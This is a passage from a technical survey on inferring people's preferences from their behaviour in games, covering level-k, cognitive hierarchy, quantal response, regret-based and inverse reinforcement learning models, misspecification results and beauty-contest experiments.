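In the beauty contest game, for example, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player names 33 and a level-2 player names 22. In the Nash equilibrium everyone names zero, but *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that groups of real players usually average between 20 and 35.

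Most versions of level-k also allow for errors. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) defines a version in which level-1 and level-2 players sometimes take an action other than their best response, but ignore the possibility that others do too. All errors are equally likely, however much they reduce the player's payoff.

Suppose Row is a level-1 player in the Selten and Chmura game. She expects Left half the time, so she values Up at 0.5x and Down at 9.5, and she chooses Down whenever x is below 19. A level-2 Row's choice also depends on Column's payoffs. If a level-1 Column would choose Left, a level-2 Row chooses Up when x is above 9. If a level-1 Column would choose Right, she chooses Down whatever x is. Because the players' behaviour changes only at these cut-offs, every value of x between two cut-offs fits the data equally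 well. The observer can therefore infer only a range for x, and a larger sample doesn't narrow it.

The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues gives players more sensible beliefs. A player who thinks k steps ahead assumes that the others think anywhere from zero to k − 1 steps. She knows the relative numbers of these shallower thinkers but overlooks anyone who thinks as deeply as she does. The share of players who think k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

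f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A k-step player believes that a fraction f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)) of the others think h steps. Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson partly because it makes each further step of thinking rarer relative to the one before, as one would expect if working memory limits how far people can reason. They found that values of τ between 1 and 2 explained results from nearly 100 games, and suggested 1.5 as a default.

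With τ at 1.5, about 22% of players choose at random, 33% think one step, 25% think two steps and 19% think three or more steps. In the beauty contest, a two-step player believes that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% name 33. She expects an average of 40 and names 27, whereas a level-2 player would name 22.

In the Selten and Chmura session, the random players alone would choose Up in 11% of rounds, which matches how often Row chose it. On this account, every Row player who thought about the game chose Down. That puts x below 19, since one-step players would otherwise have chosen Up. If one-step Columns choose Left, x must also be below 11.5, because a two-step Row would expect Left 80% of the time and choose Up at any higher value. Both zero and the true value of 10 satisfy these conditions.

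The match also depends on the value of τ. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated it from ten sets of experimental data and got between 0.51 and 0.59. At those values, more than half of all players in the model choose at random, so it predicts that Row will choose Up at least 27% of the time whatever x is. The model could not then fit the session. But those estimates came from games that people played only once, whereas Selten and Chmura's players had 200 rounds to learn what others did. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are better suited to games people are playing for the first time. As Camerer and colleagues note, when a group plays the beauty contest repeatedly, its average moves close to zero.

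Camerer and colleagues contrast their cognitive hierarchy model with QRE. In QRE, players have correct beliefs about how others will play but don't always best respond to them. In the cognitive hierarchy model, everyone who thinks at least one step best responds exactly to beliefs that can be wrong.

### Shallow reasoning with noise

Stahl and Wilson combined noisy responses with limited depth of reasoning in a 1994 model that Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players give a logit response to random play, with precision λ₁. Level-2 players give a logit response, with precision λ₂, to what they believe level-1 players do. They may be wrong about level-1 players' precision, so the model has a third parameter, λ₁₍₂₎, for the precision they believe level-1 players have. The other two of the model's five parameters are the shares of level-1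 and level-2 players.

The observer can now estimate x, but the estimate depends on what she assumes Row believes. If Row is a noisy level-1 player, then 0.5x − 9.5 = −2.09/λ, so x = 19 − 4.18/λ. The table compares this with the QRE estimate.

| Precision λ | x if Row's beliefs are correct | x if Row expects random play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| No noise | 13.7 | 19.0 |

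When λ is 1, changing only Row's beliefs raises the inferred payoff from 10.6 to 14.8. A Row who underestimates how often Column chooses Left thinks Up rarely pays off, so she avoids it even if x is large. The value 10.6 appears twice, once for a fairly precise player with correct beliefs and once for a less precise player who expects random play. An observer could therefore infer the right payoff while misunderstanding how the player thinks.

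Adding some level-0 players changes the estimate again. Suppose λ is 1, a tenth of the players choose at random, and the rest are level-1. The random players account for 5 of the 11 percentage points of Up choices, so the level-1 players must be choosing Up less often than before, and x falls from 14.8 to 13.7. If a fifth of the players choose at random, x falls to 10.3. These shares would be hard to tell apart in a session with only four Row players, especially when the observer sees only their average.

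Other models connect noise and depth differently. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe one by Goeree and Holt in which players can reason to any depth, but each step is noisier than the last. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, let players differ in precision. In one version, everyone knows how precision varies across the population. In another, each player underestimates how precise the others are. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of this second version, so underestimating other people's precision can play the same role as a limit on reasoning.

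### Players who learn

None of these models describes how a player's behaviour changes with experience. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume instead that players learn well enough to end up with little regret. They developed this approach for online advertising auctions, where advertisers bid repeatedly in a changing market.

Measured against the best single action, a player's average regret per round is at most ε if

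(1/T) Σ u(a′, bₜ) − (1/T) Σ u(aₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε for every action a′.

Here T is the number of rounds, aₜ is what she did in round t, and bₜ is what the others did. The observer doesn't need to know what the player believed or which learning rule she used. Several simple rules achieve low regret in the long run, and some use only the rewards the player has received. Assuming low regret is also weaker than assuming equilibrium, since players in any Nash or correlated equilibrium have no regret on average.

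Nekipelov and colleagues don't pick one value for the player's reward. They collect every pair of a value and an ε that fits the data, and call this the rationalizable set. In the Selten and Chmura session, Row earned an average of 0.07x + 8.29. She would have earned 9.32 by always choosing Down and 0.68x by always choosing Up. Her regret is therefore the larger of

1.03 − 0.07x and 0.61x − 8.29.

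If the observer allows a regret of 0.12 points per round, she infers that x lies between 13 and 13.8. If she allows 0.25, the range is 11.1 to 14. She has to allow 0.33, or nearly 4% of what Row earned, before the range includes the true value of 10. Nekipelov and colleagues note that the right allowance depends on how well the player learns, which the observer usually doesn't know.

An observer who wants a single answer can choose the x with the lowest regret. Nisan and Noti get 13 this way, but only because they restrict x to whole numbers. If x can take any value, regret is lowest at 13.7, the Nash answer, and they point out that the two methods always agree in games with two players and two actions. In these games, an observer who chooses the minimum therefore loses the method's tolerance for learning. The two methods don't always agree in other games.

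Some ways of learning leave players with regret. The two selfish drivers who meet every morning average 2 points each if they both stop one day and both go the next. Either driver would have averaged 2.5 by always stopping or always going while the other kept alternating.

Players can also have high regret because they are cleverer than the model allows, as Nisan and Noti acknowledge. Two selfish people may cooperate throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to punish a defection. The regret calculation leaves out this punishment because it holds the other player's actions fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, always defecting against someone who always cooperates seems to earn 10 a round instead of 8. An observer who assumed that the players had no regret would have to conclude that each values a point for the other at least a quarter as much as a point of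 their own. She would mistake the effect of a credible threat for kindness, and would do so in long relationships, where people's concern for one another is of most interest.

### Weighing every value by its regret

Nisan and Noti's quantal regret method applies the idea behind the logit response to regret. Instead of assuming that players minimise regret, it treats a whole sequence of actions as less likely the more regret it involves. The observer calculates the regret for each possible x and takes a weighted average:

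x̂ = Σ x · exp(−λ · regret(x)) / Σ exp(−λ · regret(x)).

In the Selten and Chmura session, regret is lowest when x is 13.7. Lowering x by a point from there adds only 0.07 to regret, because the players chose Up and Left together in only 7% of rounds, while raising it by a point adds 0.61, because Row chose Down in most of the rounds in which Up would have paid x. It is more plausible that Row made small mistakes, as a low x implies, than large ones, as a high x implies, so the average falls below 13.7. With λ at 3, the estimate is 10.2, close to the true 10.

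This λ applies to the average regret of a whole sequence of choices, unlike the λ of the logit response, which applies to the reward from one choice. Nisan and Noti suggest setting the regret λ to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that players would consider significant, perhaps a few per cent of a typical payoff. Here, 3% of a typical payoff is roughly 0.3 points, which gives a λ of about 3. A λ of 1 gives an estimate of 8.9 and a λ of 10 gives 12.3, and the estimate approaches the minimum-regret answer as λ grows. Nisan and Noti found that the method beat both alternatives on average across Selten and Chmura's sessions.

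The method has a Bayesian justification. Suppose the observer starts with a prior, a probability for each x before she sees the data, and assumes that the probability of the observed play falls exponentially with regret. The weighted average is then the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. But the derivation also assumes that the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is the same for every x. Nisan and Noti concede that this is not realistic, and adopt it because they lack better information.

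The estimate of 10.2 depends heavily on the prior, which treats every whole number from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Nisan and Noti observe that x must be at least 9 for the game to have its mixed equilibrium, since below that Down is always better than Up. Ruling out values below 9 would raise the estimate to 11.9. More rounds of play wouldn't reduce the prior's influence. Because the formula uses average regret, 20,000 rounds with the same frequencies would give the same estimate as 200.

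### Games played over many steps

In many social settings, an action also changes which choices come next. A driver who lets someone merge may end up behind them at the next light. An observer then has to consider both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the position it leads to.

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended QRE to games with several moves. At each move, a player gives a logit response to the payoffs she expects from then on, allowing for noise in everyone's later choices, including her own.

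Research on inverse reinforcement learning uses a closely related form of the logit response, called the soft Bellman equations. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, define an equilibrium in which every player follows them. For a player in situation s,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

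Q, the total value of an action, is the immediate reward R plus the discounted average value V of the situations that might follow. T gives the probability of each situation, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary Bellman equations define V as the value of the best action. The soft version replaces this maximum with the logarithm of a sum over all actions. The equations contain no λ, so rewards are in units of the player's noise. An observer who recovers R has therefore recovered the reward multiplied by the precision λ, and the trade-off from the Selten and Chmura session remains.

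These equations show why maximum entropy is close to the logit response. If chance plays no part, γ is 1 and a path ends in a situation with a value of zero, all the V terms along the path cancel except the one at the start. The probability of the path is exp(total reward − V(start)), so paths become exponentially more likely as their total reward rises.

The soft Bellman equations also add value for having options. Suppose one road leads to two equally good routes worth 4 points each, and another leads to a single route worth r. If a driver takes each road half the time, the 1998 model implies that r is 4, because the first road is worth 4 whichever route she then takes. Under the soft Bellman equations, the first road is worth 4 + ln 2, or about 4.7, so r must also be about 4.7. The two estimates differ only because the models treat future noise differently. An observer who uses the soft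 version will infer that the driver prefers the single route to either of the other two, which may not be true. The problem grows with the number of options and shrinks as players become more precise.

With several players, rewards also depend on what the others do. In the games that Chen and colleagues study, a player's reward for taking an action in a given situation is a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of how often the other players take each action in each of their own situations. For example, a driver might like a street less the more often others use it. The fixed amounts represent her own tastes, and the weights represent how the others' actions affect her.

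To infer both, Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts with a guess, solves for the soft-Bellman equilibrium it implies, and compares the predicted frequencies of each situation and action with the observed ones. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference and repeats. Because each round requires solving the whole game, the method brings back some of the computation that an observer can avoid by using observed frequencies directly. It also works best when the game has only one equilibrium, since otherwise the algorithm might compare the data with an equilibrium that the players aren't in. Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under a condition on the weights, but the crossing doesn't meet that condition.

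In their test, two simulated predators chased a randomly moving prey on a five-by-five grid. Their method's predictions were at least a hundred times closer to the observed behaviour, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, than those of a method that ignored how the predators affected each other. This is good evidence that the interaction matters for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the inferred rewards were correct.

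Cars and pedestrians can choose from a continuous range of speeds and directions. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, define a similar equilibrium for such settings. In this equilibrium, an action becomes exponentially less likely as its expected total cost rises. They treat each person's cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from a goal or closeness to others. Their inverse method adjusts the weights until the average features of the predicted paths match those of the observed ones. If the predicted cars drive closer together than the real cars, the observer should put more weight on keeping a distance. They contrast their approach with multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks and a noisy form of correlated equilibrium.

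These many-step models assume that players work out the consequences of each action as far ahead as the game goes, including how others will respond, and that they err only because they choose noisily at each step. The models have no separate term for a person who looks only two moves ahead, or for one who is still learning how others behave. Suppose a driver repeatedly takes a fast street that leads into a traffic jam three turns later, because she doesn't think that far ahead. An observer using a soft Bellman model will tend to infer that she doesn't much mind traffic jams.

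## Theory: what a wrong model of the player does to the inferred reward

Watching the driver in the traffic jam for longer won't show whether she doesn't mind traffic or doesn't think far enough ahead if both explanations predict the same route every day. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes, a "planner". Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, every reward would be compatible with that knowledge, because some planner would turn it into her actual behaviour.

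### Perfect and perverse planners

The simplest such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. Combined with a reward of zero everywhere, it describes a person who wants nothing and acts from habit. Another explanation gives the person a reward of one for each action she takes and zero for any other, and assumes she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This implies that she wants to do exactly what she does, including her mistakes.

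A perfect planner with the reward R also behaves exactly like a perfectly perverse planner, who always takes the worst action available, with the reward −R. Take the driver who stops at the crossing although she expects others to stop 80% of the time. She may be a perfect planner who values a point for the other driver as much as a fifth of a point for herself. Or she may want both drivers to lose points, but always choose the worst action for achieving that. Changing the payoffs at the crossing wouldn't reveal which description is right, because both imply the same behaviour in every game. The logit response has the same ambiguity, because it depends only on λ times the reward, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Researchers exclude the perverse case by assuming that λ is not negative.

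Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the right reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any such program can generate the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation needs little more than that program and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account, which describes separately what the person wants and how she goes wrong, contains more information, so it is longer. The perverse version of that account is only slightly longer still, because it adds just two changes of sign.

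Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer takes a single character. They claim only that the argument holds for reasonable languages, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from behaviour. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One is that people usually try to get what they want, which is enough to rule out the perverse planner. But it does not help with the driver in the traffic jam, who is trying to get what she wants under either explanation. To interpret her behaviour, the observer needs more specific knowledge, such as evidence from psychology about how far ahead people plan.

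Varied data can help once the observer has some knowledge to start from. For example, if he assumes that people in a laboratory want money, he can learn how they plan from games played for cash, then use that to infer what they want in settings where he doesn't know the reward. He still has to assume that people plan the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

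### What quantal response equilibrium rules out

Quantal response equilibrium is a much narrower assumption than an arbitrary planner, but it can fit any behaviour unless the observer restricts the random shocks. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that mild restrictions are not enough. In any single game, the model can still fit any behaviour that gives every action some chance of occurring, even if the shocks must average zero and be independent across actions, as long as their distributions can differ between actions. The same is true if the shocks must all have the same distribution but can be correlated.

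In the Selten and Chmura session, where Row chose Up in 11% of rounds, suppose that only Up receives a shock. If her unknown payoff x is 10, Up is worth 2.52 points less than Down on average. A shock of +3 in 11% of rounds and −0.37 in the rest averages zero and makes Row choose Up 11% of the time. If x is 0, a shock of +10 in 11% of rounds and −1.24 in the rest has the same effect. If x is 20, Up is worth 4.28 points more than Down, but a shock of −5 in 89% of rounds and +40.5 in the rest still makes her choose Up 11% of the time. Haile and colleagues point out that the choices therefore contain no information about the payoff, which is worse than an imprecise estimate.

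Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft by adding two requirements. Players must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and must choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the other actions' payoffs stay the same. The first requirement restores the upper limit of 13.7 on x. The second matters only when the observer can compare games.

Haile and colleagues also consider comparisons between games the most promising approach. If the shocks keep the same distribution when the payoffs change, the action whose expected payoff rises most cannot become less common. A milder assumption is that removing one of a player's options does not change the shocks to her remaining options. She must then choose each remaining option at least as often as before. This second test requires the other players' behaviour to stay the same, which limits the games an experimenter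 can use.

Both tests assume that something about people's errors stays the same from one game to the next. Haile and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on this, including one by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed distribution of shocks predicted behaviour poorly across games. Others found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. An observer who estimates λ in one game and uses it in another makes the same assumption.

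### Separating precision from payoff

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where 22% of players cooperate, cooperating costs a player an average of 3.17 points and gives her partner an extra 6.83. Under the logit response, her precision and kindness must therefore satisfy

λ(3.17 − 6.83w) = 1.27,

where w is the weight she puts on her partner's payoff. Both of the earlier explanations do: selfishness with a λ of 0.4, and a w of 0.37 with a λ of 2.

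The observer needs a second equation, and not every change to the game provides one. If the experimenter doubles every payoff and each player still expects her partner to cooperate 22% of the time, cooperation falls to about 7% under both explanations. Suppose instead that he secretly offers one player a one-point bonus for cooperating, which raises her payoff without affecting her partner's. If she is selfish and careless, her chance of cooperating rises only to 30%, but if she is more precise and somewhat kind, it rises to 68%. In auctions, changing the number of bidders can provide similar information, because it alters a bidder's chance of winning without altering what the item is worth to her.

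*Blind Inverse Game Theory*, by Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, estimates precision and reward together. It covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Taking logarithms of the choice frequencies, as in the earlier examples, gives linear equations for the weights multiplied by λ. The paper solves these by least squares, then separates precision from reward by assuming that the weight vector has a known length. This assumption is the normalisation, and it does not come from the data.

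Two further conditions are necessary for a unique answer. First, there must be at least as many independent equations as features. The single prisoner's dilemma fails this kind of condition. If there are too few, the method returns a set of possible answers. Second, the players must not choose all their actions equally often, since they might do so either because they don't care or because they are completely imprecise.

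Virk and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with ten actions per player and five features, using 10,000 observations. The average error in the weights was 0.12. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the true precision, 0.50 when given twice the true precision, and 1.04 when given half. The comparison favors the new method, because only the new method was given the true length of the weights. The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true weights had a length of 1, so halving every weight produces an error of 0.5, and doubling every weight produces an error of 1.

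The relative sizes of the weights are easier to recover. When Virk and colleagues gave their method a length between a tenth and ten times the true one, the estimated precision was wrong by a corresponding factor, but the proportions between the weights stayed accurate. Kindness, w, is also a proportion between two weights, so with enough independent equations an observer could find it without knowing λ. The observer can't do this in the games the method covers, because every point for the other player is a point lost. A player who puts a weight of w on the other's payoff then has a reward of (1 − w) times her own payoff, so her kindness can't be distinguished from lower precision.

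### How fast the error grows

The logit response only approximates how people choose, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the approximation gets worse. Two papers on inverse reinforcement learning appear to reach opposite conclusions about this. Both study one person acting over many steps, with no other players to predict.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a behavioural model robust to an error if every reward that fits the data under the wrong model is close to the true reward. They measure closeness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the logit response, is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. The usual models are also not robust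 to even the slightest error in the discount factor or in the assumed chances of moving from one situation to another. With either of these last two errors, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach about one half, which means they are nearly unrelated.

Two nearly indifferent drivers illustrate the result about small changes in behaviour. Suppose one driver values stopping 0.01 points more than going, and the other values it 0.01 points less. With λ at 1, the first stops 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. A tiny error in the model could make an observer confuse them, although their preferences are opposite. Confusing them is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the scale ignores how strongly each driver cares.

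The result about discounting relies on rewards that cancel out. Suppose a driver gains 90 points by entering a parking bay and loses 100 by leaving it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 points now, so the bay doesn't affect her behaviour. An observer who assumes this discount factor can add any multiple of these two rewards to the inferred reward without making the fit worse. If her discount factor is really 0.95, she would lose 5 points overall by using the bay. If the observer had added a million times the two rewards, she would lose 5 million, and the inferred reward would be almost entirely about avoiding parking bays.

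Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In the discouraging case, a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, and her behaviour departs from the assumed model only slightly, but it does so at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. The error in the inferred reward can then be very large. They argue that real biases are unlikely to line up with the data in this way. Their encouraging result is that, under two assumptions,

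average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real choice probabilities, given her true reward and the situations she meets. The formula holds if a single reward fits best and the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, with curvature at least c, as the parameters of the reward change. The fit then gets steadily worse as the observer moves away from the best-fitting reward. If a person's choices barely depend on her reward, c is close to zero and the formula allows large errors.

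The assumptions account for the difference between the two papers.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the observer considers | Any reward, unless he has reason to restrict them | Rewards with a fixed set of parameters and a single best fit |
| What counts as a large error | Ranking ways of behaving differently | Parameters far from the true ones |
| What the guarantee must cover | Every true reward and every reward that fits | The average data set from one true reward |

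The parking bay example violates the assumption that a single reward fits best, because the observer can add any multiple of the pattern to the reward without worsening the fit. Hong and colleagues' assumptions allow the two nearly indifferent drivers, but Hong and colleagues' measure treats the difference between 0.01 and −0.01 as trivial. The results therefore don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their bad cases, but the observer must then be sure that he hasn't excluded the true reward.

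The encouraging bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9. But a person who always takes the same action diverges by only 1.4 from one who picks at random. The bound guarantees that the error shrinks to zero as the model improves, but gives little information about its size when the model is only fairly good.

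Experiments by Hong and colleagues give some idea of how much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward in practice. They first simulated people who misjudged their surroundings, were short-sighted or were still learning, and found that the inferred reward became more accurate as the model did. They then had ten people play a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues treated the imitation as the true human behaviour and tried to infer from it where the pad was. As they mixed more of the imitation into a model of a near-perfect player, the inferred position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

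This is only modest evidence about human motives. The observer had to infer a single number and knew everything else about the reward. Each improvement to the model also moved it directly towards the behaviour that had generated the data, whereas a researcher revising a model of real people doesn't know which changes will bring it closer to their behaviour.

Assuming the wrong λ is harmless on Skalse and Abate's scale, because it makes the inferred reward too large or too small throughout without changing how it ranks anything. The same error does matter if the formula fixes part of the reward. Suppose a selfish driver with a λ of 1 expects others to stop 80% of the time, and an observer who knows this belief assumes that λ is 2. The formula values her own points at exactly 1, so the observer can't shrink the whole reward to compensate. He adjusts w instead and infers a weight of 0.09.

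A model can also be wrong about which options a person considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its bright packaging is all she notices. An observer who thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would have made the same choice anyway and the observer is as likely to leave options out as to add them. The worst errors in their simulations occurred when the person had overlooked the best option and had considered others that the observer didn't know about. In social life, an observer can make a similar mistake by concluding that a person decided against offering help when the idea hadn't occurred to them.

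### When beliefs about others are unknown too

In a game, the other players are part of a person's surroundings, so her beliefs about them play the same role as the chances of moving between situations do for a person acting alone. Skalse and Abate's result about those chances suggests that even a small mistake about a player's beliefs could cause a large error in the inferred reward if the observer allows any reward. They do not prove this for games.

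With a simple formula for the reward, the size of the error is easy to work out. Under the logit response, the logarithm of the odds that a driver stops at the crossing is

λ[(1 − 2p) + (5 − 2p)w],

where p is the probability she gives to the other driver stopping. Suppose she is selfish, and the observer knows λ and has unlimited data but thinks her belief is p̂. He will infer a weight of

2(p̂ − p) / (5 − 2p̂).

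If others stop 80% of the time and she thinks they stop 70% of the time, an observer who assumes her belief is correct infers a weight of 0.06. If she thinks they stop half the time, he infers 0.18. The error in the inferred weight grows steadily with the observer's mistake about her belief, much as in Hong and colleagues' result. But the formula does not contain λ, so observing drivers who choose more carefully would not reduce the error.

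The direction of the error depends on the game. At the crossing, a driver who underestimates how often others stop will stop more often herself, so she looks kind. In the stag hunt, a hunter who underestimates his partner's willingness to hunt the stag goes after hares, so he looks as if he doesn't care about the partner who needs his help.

Unknown beliefs also make it harder to separate precision from payoff. When a person acts alone, an experimenter can change her payoffs without changing anything else. But if he offers every driver a half-point bonus for stopping, each driver may also expect the others to stop more often. Suppose a selfish driver's estimate of the chance that another driver stops rises from 50% to 60%. The bonus makes stopping half a point more attractive, but her new belief makes it 0.2 points less attractive. An observer who overlooks the change in belief will estimate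 a λ that is 40% too low. The secret bonus in the prisoner's dilemma avoided this problem because it gave the player no reason to expect anything different from her partner.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore has an additional unknown in social settings, which is the player's beliefs. Even if an observer knows that a driver is selfish and has a λ of 1, the driver could stop anywhere from 27% to 73% of the time, depending on what she believes.

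### What an observer can learn from mistakes

An observer who knows what a player believes and how she makes errors can use the frequency of those errors to infer how strongly she prefers one action to another.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, by Wu, Shen, Fang and Xu, calls this the blessing of bounded rationality. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it before responding, so the follower doesn't have to guess it and the problem of unknown beliefs disappears. The table adapts an example from the paper and gives the leader's payoff first.

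| | Follower takes his worse action | Follower takes his better action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader takes her first action | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader takes her second action | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfect follower always takes the better action, so the leader should take her second action and earn 1.1. She would never learn how close the follower's two payoffs are. A follower with a λ of 8, however, takes the worse action 31% of the time. The leader then loses about 30 points on average from her second action and gains about 32 from her first. The follower's mistakes make the small gap between his payoffs important to her and also let her measure it.

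*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* proves that if the leader could see the follower's exact response probabilities, she would need to try only as many strategies as she has actions, however many the follower has. For each of her actions, she would then know every difference between the follower's payoffs. In practice she sees one response at a time and has to estimate the probabilities. The number of observations she needs is then roughly proportional to her number of actions, and rises as the follower's rarest response becomes rarer. Earlier work on perfectly rational followers had found that the number could grow exponentially in the worst case.

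Too much noise is also unhelpful. Suppose an observer who knows λ sees 1,000 choices between two actions that differ by one point. The standard error of his estimate of that difference is

1 / (λ√(1000 P(1 − P))),

where P is the probability of the better action. When λ is 0.1, the choices are almost random and the standard error is 0.63. It is lowest, at about 0.05, when λ is 2.4 and the person takes the worse action about 8% of the time. When λ is 10, she takes it about once in 22,000 choices, so the observer will probably see no mistakes at all and learn only which action she prefers.

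Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. Their method worked well at moderate levels of noise, converged more slowly when followers were very noisy, and got worse as followers approached perfect rationality. It also did better with ten leader actions tried many times each than with hundreds or thousands tried a few times each. A company or government that sets prices or rules might be able to experiment like this, but someone who only watches other people cannot. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) also uses the logit response for the follower, in games where both players choose from a continuous range of actions.

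The benefit of bounded rationality depends on knowing λ, and Wu and colleagues assume that it is known. They cite experiments with people in which λ was between 4 and 16 when payoffs ran from 0 to 1. If a follower takes the better of two actions 69% of the time, a λ of 4 implies that he prefers it by 0.2, while a λ of 16 implies only 0.05.

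## Laboratory games: how well each model predicts what people do

Laboratory games have known payoffs, so an observer can use them to estimate people's precision and how many steps ahead they reason. The beauty contest, in which players guess a number and the one closest to two thirds of the average guess wins, is a good place to start because nearly everyone wants the prize. Differences between guesses therefore mostly reflect differences in reasoning.

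### Guessing two thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the contest with groups of 15 to 18 people seated far apart in a classroom. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) per round. After each round, the players saw every number chosen, the mean and the target on a blackboard. The target was two thirds of the mean in four of the ten sessions, half the mean in three, and four thirds of the mean in the other three.

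When the target was two thirds of the mean, first-round guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody chose zero, the only equilibrium. Nearly half the guesses fell between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, close to the 33 a level-1 player would guess and the 22 a level-2 player would guess, and few fell between those ranges. When the target was half the mean, guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5 instead. This shift is good evidence that people were reasoning in steps, because a preference for particular numbers would not have changed with the target. In all the sessions, only 6–10% of players reasoned three or more steps.

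The mean guess was 36.7, which made the target 24.5. Level-2 players came much closer to it than a perfect reasoner who expected everyone else to reason perfectly too, and so guessed zero. A guess in the twenties may therefore come from someone who stopped after two steps, or from someone who worked out the equilibrium and correctly doubted that the others had.

Guesses fell from round to round, but Nagel found that the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps when she measured it from the previous round's mean. Suppose everyone names four ninths of the last mean, which is two steps below it. From a first-round mean of 36.7, the guesses fall to about 16, 7 and 3 over the next three rounds. An observer who kept measuring from 50 would credit the players with nearly three steps in the second round and nearly seven in the fourth, although their reasoning had not changed. Nagel explains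 the decline with a simple learning rule, in which each player adjusts in whichever direction would have worked better last time.

Bigger prizes and more time changed guesses less than one might expect from classroom games, where players have only a few minutes and a small prize. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared three contests in British, Spanish and German publications, which drew about 7,900 entries. Readers had one to two weeks to reply, and the prizes included a pair of business-class tickets to New York or Chicago. The most popular numbers were again about 33 and 22, but the equilibrium was now popular too. The averages ranged from 18.9 to 25.5 and the winning numbers from 13 to 17, so the readers who chose the equilibrium lost. The lowest average came from the *Financial Times*, whose rules included an example with a winning number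 of 20. Nagel and colleagues suspect that the example pulled guesses down.

### Ten experiments pooled

The beauty contest is an unusual game, so a model that suits it may fail in others. To see which model predicts best in general, Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published data sets, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and calculated the probability it assigned to people's choices in the rest, then repeated this with the games divided differently. Testing on new games matters because a model with many parameters can fit the games it was fitted to well but predict new ones poorly.

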